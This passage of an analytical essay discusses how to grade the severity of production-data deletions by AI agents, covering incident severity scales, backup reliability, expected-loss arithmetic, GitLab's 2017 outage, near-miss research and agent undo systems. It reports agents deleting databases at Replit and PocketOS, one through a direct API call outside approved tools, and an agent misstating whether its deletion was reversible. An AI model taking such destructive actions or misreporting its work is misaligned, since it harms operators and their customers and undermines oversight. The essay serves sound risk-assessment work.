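Suppose an agent deletes a welfare office's payment records, and staff fully restore them two weeks later and send all the overdue money. A family that borrowed to buy food may be back where it was if the office also pays the interest on the loan. But a family evicted in the meantime may not be, even if it receives a payment equal to the missed rent. Under the UN test, the eviction is still severe even though the database was recovered.

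The principles apply to effects on human rights, so they don't help much with a shop's missing orders. They are more useful for graver cases because they separate whether a harm can be remedied from how large it is. A loss can be impossible to repair even if it affects only one person.

### Whether AI severity scales score reversibility

Most severity scales don't consider whether damage can be reversed, or do so only in part. MIT FutureTech's scale rates ten kinds of harm at five levels and mentions reversibility only under environmental damage, where the lowest level covers minor, reversible damage. It rates property damage and financial loss by dollar amount. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, prints the same scale and traces it to earlier work by Mylius and by Hoffmann and Frase.

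MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to apply an expanded version, with thirteen kinds of harm, to reports in the AI Incident Database. The tracker's description mentions no separate rating for reversibility. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses data exported from the tracker, lists 30 severity ratings for each incident. These cover direct, indirect and inferred harm in each of ten categories, and none concerns recovery.

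On this scale, recovery can lower a rating only by reducing the loss described in the reports. If the reports leave out the recovery, as the database's Replit entry does, the model may rate the data as permanently lost. The lowest level also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the shop's $100 loss would get the same rating as no financial loss. Mylius found in 2025 that the ratings for about 20% of incidents might be one or two levels away from a human's. MIT now describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two experts. Even so, an error of one level could hide the difference between the shop's two outages.

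A scale designed for agents does include reversibility. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, grades the actions of agents that an attacker has tricked with hidden instructions:

- L0: no harmful effect.
- L1: a control blocked the harmful action.
- L2: a completed, reversible action affected only the current user.
- L3: a completed, irreversible action affected only the current user.
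- L4: the effect reached another party or shared state.
- L5: the action expanded someone's privileges.
- L6: a chain of harmful actions grew more severe.

An action counts as reversible if the environment offers an operation that restores the earlier state. Deleting a file is irreversible in Owiredu-Ashley's tests because the simulated cloud drive has no restore function. Reversibility is a property of the tool, so the grade doesn't depend on whether anyone restored the file or how long it took. The grade is therefore a fairer measure of the agent's action than the residual loss is, but a poor measure of harm.

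Reversibility also makes no difference above L3, because the checks for expanded privileges and then for effects on others come before it in the scale. The shop's order database holds customers' records and is shared by several people, so both deletions would probably be L4, as they would be if the orders had been lost permanently.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of research on when to trust and authorise agents, offers a measure closer to the residual loss. It defines an action's "operational irreversibility" as what it takes to return a system to its earlier state, which can include money, computation and time. For the thirty-hour restoration, this would come to $9,100 for recovery labour and rebuilding the orders. But it would leave out the lost sales and late parcels, because restoring the database doesn't undo them.

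### Small organisations and small losses

Grading by cost ignores the size of the business. A loss of $9,000 could close a one-person business but might barely affect a large retailer, and in both cases it would count as negligible on MIT FutureTech's scale.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites Sophos's figures for the average cost of recovering from ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. In 2025, the average was $638,000 for companies with 100 to 250 employees and $1.53 million across all sizes. On MIT FutureTech's scale, the smaller companies' loss would be minor and the overall average substantial. Yet in 2024, firms with revenue below $10 million reported an average cost of $1.2 million, more than 12% of a year's revenue.

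These numbers are only a rough guide. The 2024 average for the smallest firms was more than seven times the 2023 figure, so the survey may be unstable, and ransomware often involves costs that an accidental deletion doesn't. But the objection doesn't depend on these numbers, because equal losses get the same rating on any scale with fixed amounts, whoever suffers them.

One reply is to scale the loss to the victim's profit. The shop makes a profit of $4,800 a day, so its own share of the thirty-hour loss, $17,100, is about three and a half days' profit. The same amount would be about five minutes' profit for a retailer a thousand times larger. A register could show both the dollar amount and the number of days' profit it represents, so readers could see that the shop suffered more.

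Scaling losses to a firm's size creates the opposite problem if the scaled figure replaces the absolute amount. A bank could lose millions and leave thousands of people unable to pay their rent, and the loss might still equal only a few hours' profit. DORA, the EU law for financial firms, avoids this because its threshold for affected clients is either more than 10% of users or more than 100,000 clients. A bank with five million clients therefore passes the threshold when just over 2% of them are affected, while a firm with 200 clients passes it when 21 are affected.

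The grade also depends on whose losses the assessor adjusts for size. PocketOS is a small firm, but its outage affected rental businesses and their customers. According to the commentary to the UN principles, small enterprises can have severe effects too. An assessor who looked only at PocketOS's accounts might therefore get the wrong grade, even after adjusting for the firm's size. The assessor would need a separate calculation for a small rental office that lost its busiest weekend.

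Profit is not a useful measure of harm when someone loses family photographs or when the damage affects a free course. An assessor could instead record the share of the person's files that is gone, or the hours that students lost. Published accounts also rarely include enough financial detail to calculate the scaled figure, and none of the three main recovery cases gives the owner's profit.

US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, a public demonstration of CISA's scoring method, recommends that organisations tailor its options and values to their needs, so a small firm could treat a $5,000 loss as severe. But if every firm chose its own values, nobody could compare their grades. A shared register would therefore also need the raw figures: how long the outage lasted, how old the restored copy was, how many hours people spent on recovery and what data was never recovered.

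## How much credit a backup deserves

Downtime, labour and missing data measure how much harm a deletion did, but not how close it came to doing much more. Suppose agents delete the databases of two online shops, and both shops reopen within ten minutes at a cost of $100. The first restores its data from a continuous backup that its staff tested last month. The second has had no working backup for a year, but an engineer happened to copy the database to her laptop minutes before the deletion. If the same deletion happened a hundred times at each shop, the first would nearly always recover its data, while the second would nearly always lose all of it.

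Actual loss is a fair measure of what the customers suffered, but anyone deciding whether to give an agent a similar token also needs to know how likely recovery was.

### GitLab's deletion of 2017

GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code, wrote one of the fullest public accounts of an uncertain recovery. An engineer, rather than an AI agent, had deleted the data. *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains that the site had one main database and a replica on a second server.

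At about 17:20 UTC on 31 January, an engineer took a snapshot of the main database and loaded it into the staging environment to get fresh data for a test. The system normally did this once a day, at 01:00. That evening the load on the database rose, partly because of suspected spam and partly because a background job was deleting an employee's account that a troll had reported.

By 23:00 the replica had fallen too far behind to catch up. An engineer wiped it to copy everything across again, but the copying program hung without explanation. At about 23:30 an engineer guessed that leftover files were blocking it and tried to delete the replica's directory again but ran the command on the main server by mistake. He stopped it within a second or two, by which time only about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB remained, according to an earlier GitLab post (2017).

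The engineers then looked for a copy to restore.

| Method | Normal purpose | What the engineers found |
|---|---|---|
| Daily export to Amazon's cloud storage | Backup | Nothing. The export program was too old for the database and had been failing, and a mail server had rejected the warning emails |
| Disk snapshots in Microsoft's cloud | Restoring whole disks | Nobody had turned them on for the database servers |
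| Replica | Taking over from the main server | Empty, because an engineer had just wiped it |
| Snapshots for staging | Testing | One copy almost 24 hours old and the engineer's own, about six hours old |

The engineers used the six-hour-old copy. Staging ran on cheap, slow disks, so copying the data back took about 18 hours. The copy also lacked webhooks, the settings that make GitLab notify other programs of changes, because the staging process removes them to prevent accidental notifications. They recovered the webhooks separately and finished at about 18:00 on 1 February.

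Users lost whatever they had saved to the database after 17:20. GitLab estimated the loss at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts, or slightly more. The code survived on other servers, so GitLab was able to recreate some of the missing projects in a basic form, without their discussions.

Without the snapshot an engineer took at 17:20 for an unrelated experiment, GitLab users would have lost nearly a day of changes instead of six hours. If GitLab had not been copying its database for tests at all, it might have had nothing to restore. The outage and the six lost hours measure the harm correctly, but their severity depended on when the engineer took that snapshot.

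### Six conditions for recovery

GitLab's search shows that having a backup procedure is not enough. For an operator to recover well from a deletion, six things have to be true:

- A copy exists. GitLab's daily exports had been failing unnoticed.
- The copy is recent. The only one that PocketOS could reach at first was three months old.
- It is complete. In the case Antipov described, the backups covered only part of the database.
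- It lies beyond the agent's reach. As Jacobs points out, PocketOS's newer backups shared a "failure path" with the live data.
- Somebody can restore it. GitLab had avoided relying on Microsoft's disk snapshots partly because one had taken more than a week to restore.
- The operator learns of it in time. Rental firms spent a weekend rebuilding bookings while Railway held a copy of them.

Recovery can be doubtful even when each condition it depends on is likely to hold. If each of the six conditions has a 95% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.95^6, or about 74%. At 90% each, it falls to 53%. For a 95% chance of full recovery, each condition would need about a 99.1% chance of holding.

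The conditions for recovery usually aren't independent, because one command can defeat several of them. Suppose three conditions each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, all three conditions hold 73% of the time. If the same command always causes all three failures, the conditions all hold 90% of the time, so multiplying their separate probabilities underestimates the chance of recovery.

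Several backups can get too much credit if their failures are treated as independent. Suppose a firm has three backups, and each has a 10% chance of being unusable after a deletion. If the failures were independent, the firm would lose all three only once in a thousand deletions. But suppose that in 5% of deletions the agent's command also erases every backup. The chance of losing all three is then at least 5%, or fifty times higher. A fourth copy on the same volume would hardly reduce that risk, because the same command would erase it too.

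At GitLab, the failures of the replica and the main database were related, because an engineer wiped the main database while trying to repair the replica. GitLab had also left disk snapshots off for its database servers because it assumed that its other backups, which weren't working, were sufficient.

An assessor should ask how likely it was that a usable copy would remain after the deletion that occurred. A firm may have a fresh snapshot on 99 days out of 100, but that figure is irrelevant if the snapshot disappears along with the database, as Grigorev's visible ones did at DataTalks.Club.

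### Calculating the expected loss

Once an assessor has a chance of recovery, the expected loss combines the two possible outcomes:

expected loss = (chance of recovery × residual loss) + (chance of failure × severity without recovery)

Both shops lost $100, but suppose that either would have lost $300,000 if its database could not be recovered. The first shop, with its tested history, had a 99% chance of recovery, so its expected loss was $3,099 (99% of $100 plus 1% of $300,000). The second shop depended on someone having just made a copy. If we put the chance of that at 5%, its expected loss was $285,005.

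If a shop's backup has a 74% chance of working, as in the previous example, the expected loss is about $78,000. Nearly all of that comes from the 26% chance of failure, so the estimate depends much more on the backup's reliability than on how smoothly a successful restoration goes.

Many recoveries are partial, and the calculation can include them. Suppose there is a 90% chance of losing $100, an 8% chance of having to use an old copy and losing $20,100, and a 2% chance of losing the full $300,000. The expected loss is $90 + $1,608 + $6,000, or $7,698.

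This calculation already accounts for the backup in the chance of recovery, so an assessor who also lowers the $300,000 because of the backup counts it twice.

The chance that a restore will succeed is hard to estimate. Restoration drills provide limited evidence. A firm that has succeeded in all of its last 20 drills could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The drills may also have simulated a failed disk, whereas an agent with a broad access token can delete the disk and its backups together. Nobody has published the data needed to calculate the chance for the documented cases, so a precise figure would overstate what is known.

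The answer also depends on whose knowledge the assessor uses. On the Friday of the PocketOS deletion, Railway's staff could have known that Railway kept disaster backups, while Crane had good reason to think that everything recent was gone. Both estimates of the chance of recovery could be reasonable, so a register should specify which one it uses.

### Tested controls, a provider's help and luck

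A register can avoid false precision by recording whether the recovery came from a tested control, a provider's discretionary help, or luck. A tested control is a copy and a procedure that the operator has already used successfully under conditions like those of the deletion. Discretionary help means a host finds or releases a copy that the customer had no right to expect. Luck covers copies that somebody made for another purpose or by chance.

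None of the three main agent cases clearly involved a tested control. Replit came closest, because rollback was a documented feature that Lemkin could use without anyone's permission. But there is no sign that he had tried it before. Replit may have tested the feature, which would be some evidence that it was reliable.

DataTalks.Club and PocketOS recovered with their providers' help. Grigorev had to pay for better support before AWS staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway first indicated to PocketOS that it could not recover the database or any backups. It is unclear whether Railway would have looked as hard for a customer whose complaint drew less attention.

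GitLab had a six-hour-old snapshot mostly by luck. The snapshot process worked as intended, but it was meant for testing, and an engineer only happened to run it that afternoon.

The classification can depend on who is being assessed. An assessor could give Railway credit for its disaster backups but should not give PocketOS any, because Crane neither arranged them nor knew about them.

Providers can turn discretionary help into a control by making it a standard feature, as Railway did when it extended its 48-hour recovery window to deletions through its API. But the control can still depend on customers' settings. Replit lets owners shorten the history of their production database to six hours or disable it. Replit (2026) added daily backups in September, but owners have to turn them on, and the system skips them while an unused database is archived. After restoring one of these backups,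 an owner who wants the replaced data back has to ask Replit's support staff, so one product can offer both a control and a recovery that depends on the provider's help.

### Why lucky recoveries mislead people

Recording luck matters because people tend to treat a lucky escape as evidence of safety. Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and their colleagues have tested this in a series of experiments, using "near miss" to mean an event that could well have ended in disaster but did not, largely by chance.

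In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had students and NASA staff evaluate project managers. Participants gave similar ratings to managers whose projects had escaped failure by chance and managers whose projects had simply succeeded. In a second experiment, participants used estimates of wheel damage to plan a simulated vehicle's daily operations, and students earned money according to their results. According to the study's supplement, everyone saw data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group made riskier choices.

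Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin later argued, in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), that news of a lucky escape lowers people's sense of danger. According to OHS Online's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011), this affected flood insurance and evacuation decisions among both professional risk experts and the general public.

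How people interpret a near miss can reverse its effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about a household, a cruise and an oil rig. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur, but seeing it as a disaster that almost happened could prompt them to act.

Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, compared three groups facing a hurricane threat. One had no information about earlier storms, one read about a near miss without damage, and one read about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. Those who read about the near miss without damage were less likely to take precautions than either of the other groups. Their general willingness to take risks hadn't changed, but they felt more optimistic, which helped explain their choices.

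This suggests that the cleanest recoveries from deletions may be the most misleading. A team that gets its data back in ten minutes sees no damage and may conclude that the agent's permissions are acceptable. PocketOS's customers had a much more obvious warning. The experiments used hypothetical storms and simulated operations, so they don't show how strong the effect would be for engineers dealing with their own databases.

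Before the space shuttle Columbia was lost, foam had broken off shuttles on other flights without causing a disaster. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that the investigating board blamed NASA's safety climate for the agency's failure to see such foam loss as a near miss.

AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* uses the researchers' terms "resilient" for near misses in which good prevention averted harm and "vulnerable" for those in which luck averted it. It adds that these are mostly different ways of seeing the same event. An operator's impression that "the backups worked" is therefore weak evidence of good prevention, and an assessor should ask for records of earlier restorations.

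### Undo systems for agents

Developers can also build recovery into an agent's tools. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early system of this kind, in which people judge an agent's actions after seeing the results and undo the bad ones.

GoEX offers two ways to undo a database change. In the first, the language model writes a command and a second command to reverse it. GoEX tries the pair on a small imitation of the database, which the model also designs, and shows the user the result. In the second, GoEX holds the change open as an unfinished transaction until the user accepts it or rejects it, in which case the database discards it. The second method guarantees that a rejected change is undone, but it runs more slowly and may make other users wait. The first is weaker because the same model writes the command, its reversal and the test, so one mistake could affect all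 three.

For other services, GoEX kept a table of reversals and recorded whether each had worked. When the table had no reversal for an action, GoEX prompted the model for one. Patil and colleagues acknowledged that this gave no guarantees, but they wanted to let the model be wrong "at most once". Even one failed reversal is too many if the action deletes a production database.

GoEX could not reverse a sent email, so for actions like this it limited what the agent could reach. If a user asked to send a message on the chat service Slack, GoEX would supply credentials for Slack but not for the user's bank. This reduces the possible damage but does not make any of it reversible.

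*POLAR* (2026), which scores how reversible an agent's proposed action is, describes two other systems. SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) plans a compensating step for each part of a task and runs these steps in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS (Chen and colleagues) keeps a list of executed actions, which a separate "undo agent" can reverse. STRATUS keeps or reverses each group of changes based on a measure of how severe the system's problems are.

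In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the working agent can request a rollback. It gives a reason, returns to an earlier state and keeps a lesson about what went wrong. The request can't change anything directly, which limits misuse. However, the agent has to recognise its mistake before it can make the request. Replit's agent admitted its mistake but was wrong about whether it could be undone.

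All these systems are better at restoring what they control than at reversing effects elsewhere. Zhai and colleagues note that a developer can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can only partly restore the outside world. *Always-On Agents* adds that undoing an action depends on a record made when the agent acted. At PocketOS, an undo system that covered only approved tools would probably not have recorded the agent's direct call to Railway.

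Waghmare and Sufi tried to estimate how many agent tools allow a reliable undo. Of the 536 tools they classified, 203 change something, and they labelled 31 of those as exactly restorable and 115 as irreversible. These labels are drafts. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools with an AI system's help, only 75 of his ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 of the other 73 were more pessimistic. The counts also don't reflect how often agents use each tool.

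Whether an undo works can depend on the browser and the kind of text box. In one set of experiments, researchers closed a browser tab and reopened it with the browser's own restore function. Unsaved text in a simple box returned in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and unsaved text in a richer editor returned in none of the three. Their classifier can treat an action as restorable if the system first saves the earlier state, but as no more reversible than before if the save fails.

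### Three rules for crediting a recovery

A register could use any of three rules. The first gives full credit for a successful recovery, so the assessor grades only the remaining loss. The second gives credit only for controls that someone tested beforehand, and otherwise the assessor grades the event as if the recovery had failed. The third requires two grades, one for what happened and one for how severe it would have been without recovery.

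| Event | What happened | Severity without recovery | Basis of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop with a tested history | $100 lost | $300,000 lost | Tested control |
| Shop with a copy on a laptop | $100 lost | $300,000 lost | Luck |
| Replit | About a day without the records | The records lost for good | Documented feature that the user had apparently not tested |
| DataTalks.Club | A day offline, labour and a higher bill | 2.5 years of course data lost | Provider's help |
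| PocketOS | A weekend of disruption | Three months of records lost | Provider's help |
| GitLab, 2017 | About 18 hours offline and six hours of changes lost | Nearly a day of changes lost, or the whole database | Mostly luck |

The full-credit rule uses only the second column. It is the simplest rule and the easiest to check, and it suits anyone who wants to know how much harm agents have done. But it gives the two shops the same grade, so a reader can't tell which should change its practices.

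Crediting only tested controls distinguishes shops that tested their backups from shops that didn't, and gives firms a reason to run drills. However, it would grade PocketOS as having permanently lost three months of records, which didn't happen. Adding up such grades would overstate the harm. The rule also needs a definition of "tested", including how recent the test must be and whether a provider's own tests count. Under a strict definition, small firms that rely on their hosts would get the worst grades even when the hosts' systems were sound.

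Two grades keep the actual harm separate from the possible harm. Assigning both takes more work, and the second grade depends on which safeguards the assessor imagines failing. At GitLab, users would have lost nearly a day's changes if only the 17:20 snapshot had been missing, but perhaps the whole database if the daily snapshot had been missing too. Two grades also don't distinguish the shops unless the register records the basis of recovery. With that addition, the third rule seems the best of the three, because a reader can work out the results of the other two from it.

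Some engineers will object that grading incidents without regard to backups penalizes firms for good engineering. In its postmortem, GitLab described the ideal environment as one in which people can make mistakes and recover easily, with little or no effect. A firm that has paid for such an environment has made its agents' mistakes less harmful. If a register still reports that an agent "could have" destroyed $300,000 of data, the firm may look careless and be less willing to report its next recovery.

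This is a good objection to a register that publishes only how severe the damage would have been without recovery. Under the third rule, however, the firm's investment lowers the grade for what happened, and the note that the firm used a tested control explains why the larger loss was unlikely. Full credit does less for good engineers because it values their work the same as a copy that happened to be on a laptop.

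The objection is still partly right, because journalists and customers may quote the larger figure without the note. A register could reduce this risk by publishing totals only for actual harm and using the second grade only to compare similar systems. It should also check that the earlier test matched the threat. If the agent held credentials that could delete the backups, a successful drill against disk failure is weak evidence that the firm would have recovered, and the assessor should treat the control as untested.
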